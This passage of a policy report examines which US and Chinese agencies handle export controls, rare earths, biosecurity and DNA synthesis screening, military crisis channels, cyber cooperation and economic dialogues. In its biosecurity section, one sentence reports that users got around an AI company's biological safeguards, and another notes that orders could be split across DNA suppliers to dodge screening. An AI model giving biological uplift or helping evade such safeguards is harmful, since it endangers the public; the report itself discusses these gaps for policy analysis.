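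MOFCOM also keeps several lists of foreign companies. Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use goods to companies on its export control list, to which it added 28 American organisations in January 2025, most of them in the defence industry. MOFCOM and other departments also run an unreliable entity list, and they can bar companies on it from trading with or investing in China altogether. Under a separate 2021 law, the foreign ministry can announce sanctions on people and companies.

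Other ministries get involved when an export control affects their work. MIIT sets quotas for mining and refining rare earths, so it influences supply before MOFCOM sees any licence application. The NDRC intervenes mainly through its plans for strategic industries and its screening of foreign investment. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. In 2020 they added personalised recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue is the nearest Chinese equivalent to Commerce's action against Anthropic, though the two ministries published the category before they used it.

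### The rare earth controls

In April 2025 MOFCOM began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric cars and missiles. On October 9 it announced a much larger package that added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing technology and equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds.

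The package also covered goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed MOFCOM's permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. MOFCOM would have decided case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making the most advanced chips and for developing AI with potential military uses. That would have given a Chinese ministry influence over chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington had long claimed similar power over foreign chips made with American technology.

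China announced its rule on foreign-made products ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, and each government then suspended its new rule for a year. The Chinese rule had been due to start in December, so it never took effect.

On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension ran out, MOFCOM extended it by two months. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes this as the two governments formalising an extension of their truce. Trump and Xi had already agreed on the date, January 10, at an earlier meeting, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. MOFCOM later did the same for an older ban on selling certain metals to the United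 States. That leaves the Chinese controls as follows in December 2026:

| Control | Began | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| October package, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban in principle on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
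| Ban on dual-use goods for the U.S. military | December 2024 | In force |

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, called the November 24 extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift interprets the short rare earth extension as a reminder that China decides whether exports continue. Both can be right, because renewing a suspension two months at a time allows trade to continue while preserving the threat of restoring the controls. The controls that matter most to arms makers have stayed in force throughout.

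### Counterparts who cannot make the bargain

BIS and MOFCOM's export control bureau are formal counterparts in the sense that they do much the same work. Both keep lists of goods and companies, judge licence applications and try to find out who will really use a product. Their officials can usefully explain a new rule to each other or look into a delayed shipment, and they have had a channel for exchanging such information since 2023.

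Neither can offer the other side what it most wants. Kessler reportedly told colleagues that listing Megaspeed was "a decision for the secretary", and Lutnick said he needed to check with the president. BIS cannot take a Chinese company off the Entity List unless every department on the committee agrees or the president steps in. MOFCOM announced the November 24 suspension "upon approval", without saying who approved it. By law that would normally be the State Council, and because Trump and Xi had discussed the matter in person, an official in the bureau probably would not change the terms alone.

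MOFCOM is also a full ministry that takes part in the trade negotiations, while BIS is one bureau of a department that does not lead them. The new Board of Trade, which first met on November 13, has not changed that. If China asks for better access to chips during the AI talks, Bessent can take the request to Trump, but BIS would still have to write the rule and issue the licences. A deal between the leaders can therefore stall in the agencies, as Trump's own approvals reportedly did at Commerce for six months.

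## Who is responsible for biosecurity?

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms and toxins, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who might misuse them. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) distinguishes it from biosafety, the prevention of accidental exposure and leaks. Chinese uses the same term, *shengwu anquan*, for both, and China's Biosecurity Law also covers epidemics, invasive species and human genetic samples. A Chinese delegation on "biosecurity" could therefore include officials whose work Americans would call public health or agriculture.

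Biosecurity appears on AI agendas because a model might guide someone with little training through work that once required an expert. AI can also design new genetic sequences, and NIST has warned that current screening tools might fail to recognise dangerous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions that someone still has to physically make and test a design, and that many designs may not work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its models' biological safeguards, but it described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

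Neither government wants this ability to spread to terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put help with biological weapons on their short list of risks for the AI talks. The work is spread across many agencies in both countries:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing departments together | National Security Council staff | National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism |
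| Funding and overseeing research | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), mainly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | MOST and the National Health Commission |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | OSTP for policy; NIST, HHS and the FBI for carrying it out | No body with a published mandate |
| Controlling human disease | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with the states | National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which oversees China CDC |
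| Controlling animal and plant disease | Department of Agriculture | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Checks at the border | Customs and Border Protection, with the CDC and the Department of Agriculture | General Administration of Customs |
| Biological weapons diplomacy | State Department | MFA |
| Testing AI models for biological risks | CAISI | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

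### The May 2025 order and what is in force

The United States has no general biosecurity law. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which puts enforceable duties on laboratories that hold listed organisms and toxins. For most other research, the government's main power is to withhold funding.

On May 5, 2025, Trump used that power in Executive Order 14292, which paused federally funded gain-of-function research that might be dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The order directed OSTP to end funding for potentially dangerous research of this type in "countries of concern". Mondaq, a legal news service, gives China as the example. The order also gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace a Biden-era policy on risky research. That policy had been due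 to take effect on May 6, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the administration released it on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Its main rules are:

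- Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. The policy lists seven outcomes that count, such as making an organism resistant to treatment or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society.
- A single independent panel must review research that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it.
- Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or work elsewhere abroad by institutions or people of concern.
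- A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The 2025 pause stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The deadlines run from July 20, which gave the government until mid-October to set up the panel and until November 17 to list the entities of concern. Agencies have until January 16, 2027, to finish implementing the policy, so the pause probably still covers much of this research in December 2026.

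The ban on research in countries of concern also covers harmless work. The policy exempts purely computational biology unless an entity of concern takes part. NIH officials can therefore discuss laboratory safety with Chinese officials but cannot fund a joint study in China, even one on detecting dangerous sequences designed by AI.

### The Biosecurity Law and the 2023 reorganisation

China's Biosecurity Law took effect on April 15, 2021. The "central leading body for national security" decides strategy, according to the China Daily's version of the law, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). This body is the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. Below it, the law creates a coordination mechanism, whose members include the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and military bodies. The mechanism monitors risks, runs an information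 platform and investigates unexplained incidents. The law gives the mechanism an office but does not specify which ministry houses it.

The departments hold most of the powers over laboratories and companies. Health, science or agriculture officials can stop prohibited biotechnology research and fine those responsible between 1 million and 10 million yuan (about $140,000 to $1.4 million), or more if they profited heavily. Customs can suspend the entry of people and goods after a serious incident abroad, but needs the State Council's approval to close a port or border. The MFA's arms control department has no power over laboratories, but it coordinates the ministry's AI policy and handles the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. It could therefore follow both subjects in a conversation about AI and biological weapons.

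The 2023 reorganisation of China's government moved some of this work from MOST to the National Health Commission. The commission took over MOST's biotechnology development centre and control of human genetic resources, such as blood and DNA samples. Foreign researchers need approval to use these resources, so American scientists now deal with a different ministry. The 2020 Biosecurity Law still gave control of them to the science department until China's legislature amended it on April 26, 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

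China created the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration in 2021, under the National Health Commission, after the early failures of the COVID-19 response. It oversees China CDC, which has the technical staff and, according to China CDC's *Office of Laboratory Management*, a central role in laboratory biosafety nationwide. The American CDC combines more of these tasks in one agency, but it depends on the states for much of its data and for most public health orders.

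### Who could agree to screen DNA orders?

Laboratories often order genes online from companies that build DNA to a customer's design. A terrorist could do the same, so many companies check orders before they ship them. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, describe how this works:

1. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
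2. If there is a match, the company checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It does the same for anyone who wants to buy a synthesis machine.
3. If doubts remain, the company holds the order and reports it to the authorities.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

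The White House did part of this on November 5, when it issued a policy that the 2025 order had required 15 months earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. New machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

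Several agencies carry out the policy. NIST writes the standards and tests the screening systems, while HHS and the Department of Agriculture jointly publish the list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Reports of suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The rules do not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding it may not get.

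*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on one in *Science*, quotes biologists who pointed out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but noted that someone could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it.

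American negotiators could therefore promise that federally funded buyers will use approved suppliers, but not that every American supplier will screen, because that takes an act of Congress. Both chambers have bipartisan bills on this, but any that have not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

China has no compulsory screening either. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, suggests that it could be based on Article 63 of the Biosecurity Law, which requires departments and military bodies to monitor how people obtain and transfer organisms that could serve as weapons. The law's control lists may provide a firmer basis. Anyone who buys listed equipment or "special biological factors" must register the purchase, and China Daily's version of the law sets fines of up to 1 million yuan for failing to register. But this duty applies to buyers,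 so China would probably still need a new rule to make DNA companies check their orders.

Such a rule would need several ministries. The National Health Commission is the most plausible leader, because the main danger is human disease and the commission took over the biotechnology centre. The agriculture ministry would have to cover animal and plant diseases, and MOFCOM exports. The CAC might also have a say, since Wang and colleagues consider it unclear whether customers' orders count as "important data" that need a security assessment before leaving the country. Only the coordination mechanism or the State Council could easily bring all these bodies together. OSTP's usual counterpart, MOST, could explain the science but probably could not commit China to the rule.

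BGI and GenScript, two large Chinese companies, already have some experience with screening because they belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, but figures in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) imply that it had only about an eighth of the market by value in 2023. If both figures are roughly right, China has many small suppliers, which a voluntary system is most likely to miss.

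American rules may affect some Chinese companies even without an agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening so they can sell in the American market. More than ten companies, including some in Germany and Austria, had declared that they followed the 2024 American guidance, and Wang and colleagues expected multinationals operating in China to do the same. Suppliers that sell only to Chinese laboratories do not have the incentive of American sales.

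Wang and colleagues also object to how existing systems judge customers. Many use American export control lists, so a Chinese university might fail the check because the United States had blacklisted it for work unrelated to biology. The researchers want China to build its own database and software and to help write international standards. A common rule could allow for this by setting the minimum sequence length and the types of organism to check for, and letting each country decide which customers to trust.

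### Lapsed contacts and the Tianjin guidelines

The two health ministries began formal cooperation in 1979, under the Science and Technology Agreement. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the American CDC built up an office in Beijing that trained Chinese epidemiologists and worked closely with China CDC. Washington then cut the office back, and Reuters reported in March 2020 that its staff had fallen from about 47 to 14 in the years before the pandemic. One of the lost posts belonged to an American epidemiologist who worked inside China CDC and left in July 2019, a few months before the first known COVID-19 cases.

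The pandemic and the dispute over its origin did further damage. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases of health and genetic information. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, so officials from the two countries no longer meet there as fellow members.

Scientists have kept up more of their contacts. In 2021 Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. These are ten non-binding principles for codes of conduct, covering matters such as managing risks during research and taking care over what to publish. China wanted the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the guidelines, but the 2022 review conference did not.

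The guidelines still gave people in both countries experience of writing a common text on biosecurity. Zhang Weiwen of the Tianjin centre helped to write them and also co-wrote a paper calling for an independent Chinese screening system. Zhang evidently favours cooperation with Americans but objects to American control of the database. Zhang could help the two governments find wording that both would accept but, like Johns Hopkins, has no power to make a company screen.

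### Is biosecurity easier to discuss than cyber?

Asia Society thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on biosecurity than on AI-assisted hacking. The best reason to think so is that both governments have renounced biological weapons by treaty, and an engineered epidemic could easily spread back to the country that released it, while both hack foreign networks for intelligence. Any limit on AI-assisted hacking would therefore affect a tool they both use.

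ChinaTalk also argues that screening DNA orders reduces a country's own risk whatever the other country does, unlike arms control, where a country that keeps its promise is worse off if the other cheats. Washington and Beijing could each adopt rules, publish figures such as the share of suppliers that screen, and build some trust before trying anything harder. The cost looks low, since companies with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. DNA suppliers would do the work, so neither country would have to slow its AI companies.

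The argument is fairly convincing for parallel rules, but less so for sharing sensitive information. To catch someone who splits an order between an American and a Chinese supplier, the two governments would have to exchange details of suspicious customers. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Beijing would do this readily. American officials might also worry about giving a rival a list of the sequences their screening can detect.

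The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 makes biosecurity harder to discuss. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) states that a laboratory accident "likely caused" the pandemic. A Chinese government white paper of April 2025 rejects that explanation and suggests that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Officials who raise laboratory safety may therefore seem to be reopening the dispute over blame, even if they only want to discuss future risks.

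Each government also suspects the other of working on biological weapons. The State Department has repeatedly raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins and organisms, while Chinese officials have demanded inspections of the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick and of American-supported laboratories abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could settle such disputes. In September 2025 Trump promised an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but such a system would need data that governments prefer to keep secret. ChinaTalk advises starting with direct talks on screening, outside the convention and the World Health Organization, so that these disputes do not dominate the talks.

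The two countries would find it much harder to work together on a suspicious outbreak than on a screening rule. An American epidemiologist would probably want to call China CDC, which would have many of the samples and much of the data. But under the Biosecurity Law, the coordination mechanism organises the investigation and its member departments release major findings, so China CDC's scientists might have to wait for permission to share what they had found.

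## Who speaks for the armed forces and the cyber agencies?

American and Chinese officers meet more often than the two countries' biosecurity officials do. In November 2026 alone, they held talks on crisis communication in Washington and on safety at sea in Shanghai. Most attendees can explain a position or pass on a message, but they cannot give operational orders, such as telling a ship to turn round.

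### Why the ranks do not match

American military orders go from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to regional commanders, such as the head of Indo-Pacific Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, advises the president and the secretary but commands no forces.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Communist Party. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs, commands it and passes orders to five regional theatre commands. The Ministry of National Defense deals mostly with foreign militaries and the public.

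| American body | Closest Chinese body | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Defence minister | The minister commands no forces; a CMC vice chair is closer in power |
| Office of the under secretary for policy | CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation | The Chinese office manages foreign contacts and has less say over strategy |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Joint Staff | CMC's Joint Staff Department | The Chinese department helps to direct operations |
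| Indo-Pacific Command | Eastern, Southern and Northern theatre commands | One American commander faces several Chinese ones |

The defence minister, Dong Jun, took office in December 2023 without the seat on the CMC that his predecessors normally held. His work is largely diplomatic, and in November 2026 he visited Italy and Britain. According to China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the ministry's spokesman described the trip at a press conference in the CMC's international cooperation office. This suggests that the ministry is barely separate from the commission's staff.

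American officials have therefore tried to reach the CMC directly. In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sought a call with one of its vice chairs, but China offered its defence minister instead, and he and the minister did not speak until April 2022. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met the senior vice chair, Zhang Youxia, in Beijing in August 2024.

That contact did not last. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, which left Xi and one general as the only active members of the commission at that point. A purge can end a working relationship as abruptly as an American election can. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military*, suggest that this may be an awkward time for Beijing to have its military tested.

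Party control also affects officers lower down. A theatre commander shares authority with a political commissar and works through a Party committee, so in a crisis he may have to consult others before he says anything to an American.

### The standing military channels

| Channel | Who takes part | Interrupted | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Telephone Link | The two defence ministers or other senior officials | Never formally; China refused a call in February 2023 | The ministers spoke by video on April 16, 2024 |
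| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | A U.S. deputy assistant secretary; a deputy head of the CMC's international cooperation office | August 5, 2022 | January 8–9, 2024 |
| Maritime safety talks | Indo-Pacific Command and its naval and air forces; the Chinese navy and air force | August 5, 2022 | April 3–4, 2024 |
| Theatre commander calls | The heads of Indo-Pacific Command and the Southern Theatre Command | August 5, 2022 | September 10, 2024 |

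China cancelled the last three after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It had also broken off military contacts over American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the channels when they met in California in November 2023.

The **Defense Telephone Link** between the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry opened in 2008, and in 2015 the two sides agreed on how to use it in a crisis. China did not include the link among the exchanges it cancelled or suspended in August 2022, but its refusal to take Austin's call during the balloon crisis had the same effect as suspending it. Even when a call goes through, the Chinese minister may lack the American official's authority to give orders.

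At the **Defense Policy Coordination Talks**, civilian Pentagon policy officials and PLA officers discuss disputes and plan future contacts. Michael Chase, then the deputy assistant secretary for China, and Major General Song Yanchao restarted the talks in Washington in January 2024.

The **maritime safety talks** are based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Officers discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, using rules of behaviour that the two defence ministries adopted in 2014. The latest session took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. Chinese accounts of how it ended differ slightly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on the agenda for 2027, while China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative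 Agreement* (2026) says they only exchanged ideas about topics.

The **theatre commander calls** come closest to linking the people who would direct a battle. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead operations against Taiwan, did not join the call.

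The two militaries disagree about what such channels are for. American officials want them most when relations are bad. China wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating close to it, and Chinese officers have argued that the channels make those operations safer. By that reasoning, refusing to talk is a way to put pressure on the United States.

### Has anyone signed the crisis memorandum?

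During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two militaries promised to finish "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions this only after the eight numbered results of the visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments promised to accelerate the work.

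There is no public evidence that anyone had signed the memorandum by early December. The working group on the subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, the principal director for China in the Pentagon's policy office, led the U.S. side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the CMC's international cooperation office, led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the Pentagon statement in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

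The Pentagon says the group meets annually, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) describes this as its fourth meeting. Officials first met under a similar name in October 2020. If that was the first of the four, the group has missed several years.

Part of the delay may have come from Washington. On November 15 the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks. The sources said the two sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This second-hand account does not identify which American officials objected or why.

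Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". A week later, a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry whether it would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. The spokesman, Chen Xi, replied that the two militaries were keeping up regular dialogue, but did not mention an invitation or a signed memorandum.

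A signed agreement could specify who calls whom and how soon the other side should reply. It would be harder to get a Chinese officer to answer before the Party leadership had decided what to say, and waiting for that decision is one plausible reason earlier calls went unanswered.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. China published an equivalent sentence in its account, but the two governments issued no joint document.

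The White House appears to have led the work on the American side, though neither government has published a record of who drafted the sentence. National Security Council staff had co-led the American team at the Geneva AI talks that May, and Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, prepared the leaders' meetings. The normal diplomatic channel on nuclear weapons was closed at the time because China had suspended arms control talks with the State Department in July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

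In June 2026 Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. It probably cost both of them little. The United States had already adopted a broader policy in 2022, which keeps a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, and it leaves out a good deal:

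- It does not restrict the use of AI to detect a missile launch, select targets or advise a leader who has only minutes to respond.
- It does not define human control. A president who approved a machine's recommendation without time to check it might satisfy the wording.
- It does not cover conventional weapons, or cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear forces.
- It has no means of verification and no body to follow it up.

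By June 2024, China had declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments supported, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

The two leaders may have gone further in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this agreement was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. If his account is accurate, the new understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, but "involve" is weaker than "control". Bessent was a natural person to announce it because he leads the AI talks, but the Treasury has no authority over how the armed forces use AI.

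Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that day. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) lists nuclear risks among the subjects on which they agreed. The language of the agreement was general and included no specific steps to carry it out, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

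### Matching the cyber agencies

| American body | Main cyber work | Closest Chinese body |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command | Military operations in computer networks | The PLA's Cyberspace Force, created in April 2024 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepting communications; protecting classified systems | Cyberspace Force and Ministry of State Security (MSS) |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helping civilian agencies and companies defend themselves | The emergency response centre CNCERT and the CAC; Ministry of Public Security (MPS) for network protection |
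| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigating cybercrime and foreign spies | MPS for crime; MSS for spies |

The FBI has two counterparts because China divides the FBI's work between two agencies. The MPS handles ordinary crime, while the MSS catches foreign spies at home and also spies abroad. An FBI agent investigating an online fraud would ask the MPS for help. If the hackers work for Chinese intelligence, the MSS will know more but has strong reasons not to help.

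CISA can only advise most private companies, while the MPS can enforce its graded protection rules on Chinese companies. CNCERT's technical work is closer to CISA's, and its staff would be easier to talk to about malware than officials who run investigations or spy.

Cyber Command and the Cyberspace Force are the closest match in formal role, but probably the hardest pair to use for talks. Both plan operations that depend on secrecy, and neither could explain its methods without giving the other a chance to block them.

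### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Each government also promised to respond to requests for help investigating malicious cyber activity from its territory.

The United States had put pressure on China first. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended an earlier cyber working group in response. In 2015 the administration prepared sanctions. Shortly before his visit to Washington, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Party commission that oversees the police, courts and security services, to negotiate. Meng had authority over both the MPS and the MSS, which no foreign ministry diplomat had.

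The agreement set up a ministerial dialogue that was due to meet twice a year. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security led the US side, and the FBI and intelligence agencies took part. Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side, which also included the MSS, the justice ministry and the CAC. The dialogue met in December 2015 and in June and December 2016. The two governments also ran a joint exercise and set up a hotline for requests that had stalled at lower levels.

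Detected intrusions fell, though the agreement was only one possible cause. The security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It found a marked decline that began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The 2014 charges, public exposure of Chinese hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the PLA could all have contributed. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions against seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the agreement.

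Detected break-ins may also have fallen partly because much of the spying moved from the PLA to the MSS and its contractors, who were often better at avoiding detection. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was by then well outside its limits. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it accused of working with the MSS to break into companies that managed other firms' computer systems.

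The agreement, together with the threat of sanctions, probably reduced one kind of hacking for perhaps two years. The agreement also gave American officials a named person to complain to and a promise to cite. But the two governments had no agreed way to prove a violation, and China always denied that its government stole trade secrets.

Neither government formally cancelled the agreement. The Trump administration replaced the 2015 dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017, and reaffirmed the earlier promises. The trade dispute then displaced it. When the US Trade Representative accused China of continued cyber theft in 2018, the dialogue meant to handle such complaints was no longer meeting.

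### When the experts are also the accused

The agencies that know the most about cyber intrusions also tend to carry them out. The United States blamed hackers linked to the MSS for a large attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. In March 2025 it charged two MPS officers with directing hackers for hire. Chinese police put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list in April 2025. That October, the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into China's national time service.

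Some of the accusations concern preparations for war. According to China-US Focus, General Timothy Haugh, then head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon and other groups linked to China wanted to be able to disrupt foreign military intervention. An agreement modelled on the 2015 one would not cover such hacking, because the hacking has a military rather than a commercial purpose.

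These accusations make it harder even to meet. An officer facing American charges cannot safely travel to Washington, and an intelligence official may have to deny an operation that the other side has already documented. Sharing technical information is also risky. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the MSS can obtain these reports. An American who tells a Chinese colleague about an unfixed flaw may therefore be helping Chinese intelligence break into foreign networks.

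The 2015 dialogue dealt with this partly by having ministers responsible for police work and homeland security lead the talks, while the intelligence services took part without having to speak for their governments. The police channel still works on some subjects. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that joint work on illegal drugs had recently led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. The FBI and the MPS could probably extend this cooperation to online fraud or criminal gangs that use AI to hack companies.

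They would find it much harder to deal with an attack that one government suspected the other of ordering. If an American official used the new AI incident channel to ask about an intrusion into a power company, the Chinese official would probably have to ask the MSS or the PLA, either of which might be responsible. The American would have little way to check the answer except through the NSA.

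## What have the standing economic and scientific channels done?

American and Chinese trade officials and scientists have a much longer record of regular contact than the cyber agencies. They also mostly discuss things that each side can check for itself, such as tariff rates, soybean shipments or earthquake data. These are the main channels:

| Channel and starting year | Leads | Meetings | How it ended or changed |
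|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Agreement, 1979 | OSTP and the State Department; MOST | A joint commission about every two years, and agencies more often | Lapsed in August 2024; renewed in narrower form that December |
| Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT), 1983 | Commerce Secretary, later with the U.S. Trade Representative; a vice premier from 2004 | Usually once a year | Last met in November 2016 |
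| Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), 2009 | Secretaries of State and the Treasury; a state councillor and a vice premier | Once a year, eight times | Replaced in 2017 |
| Climate channel, 2021 | John Kerry, then John Podesta; Xie Zhenhua, then Liu Zhenmin | Several times in most years | Stopped in January 2025 |
| Economic and financial working groups, 2023 | Treasury; Ministry of Finance and the central bank | Every few months | Apparently lapsed in January 2025 |
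| Commerce working group, 2023 | A Commerce under secretary; a vice minister of MOFCOM | Twice in 2024 | Apparently lapsed in January 2025 |
| Economic and trade consultation mechanism, 2025 | Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer; He Lifeng | Eight rounds by September 2026 | In use |

### The large economic dialogues

The JCCT handled specific commercial complaints. Working groups tried to settle them during the year, and the leads took up the unresolved ones at the annual meeting. This worked well in April 2004, when Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone indefinitely a rule that would have required wireless devices sold in China to use a Chinese encryption standard called WAPI.

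Some promises depended on people who had not taken part in the talks. In 2010 China promised not to favour products based on Chinese-owned intellectual property in government purchasing. But many provinces and cities had their own lists of favoured products, and the State Council had to order them to comply in 2011 and again in 2016.

The S&ED was much larger. It grew out of an economic dialogue that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson began in 2006. The Obama administration added a diplomatic and security track under the State Department. About 200 American officials travelled to Beijing for the 2010 meeting. By 2016 the published results of the diplomatic track alone ran to more than 100 items, many of them commitments to hold further talks. The most ambitious economic result was China's agreement in 2013 to negotiate an investment treaty that would open every sector except those on a list,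 but the negotiations were unfinished when Obama left office.

Trump abandoned the S&ED in his first term, as The Edge Singapore notes. In April 2017 he and Xi replaced it with four smaller dialogues. The economic dialogue met only once, in July, and produced no joint statement. Both delegations cancelled their press conferences. The JCCT stopped meeting. In 2018, the two governments began raising tariffs on each other's goods.

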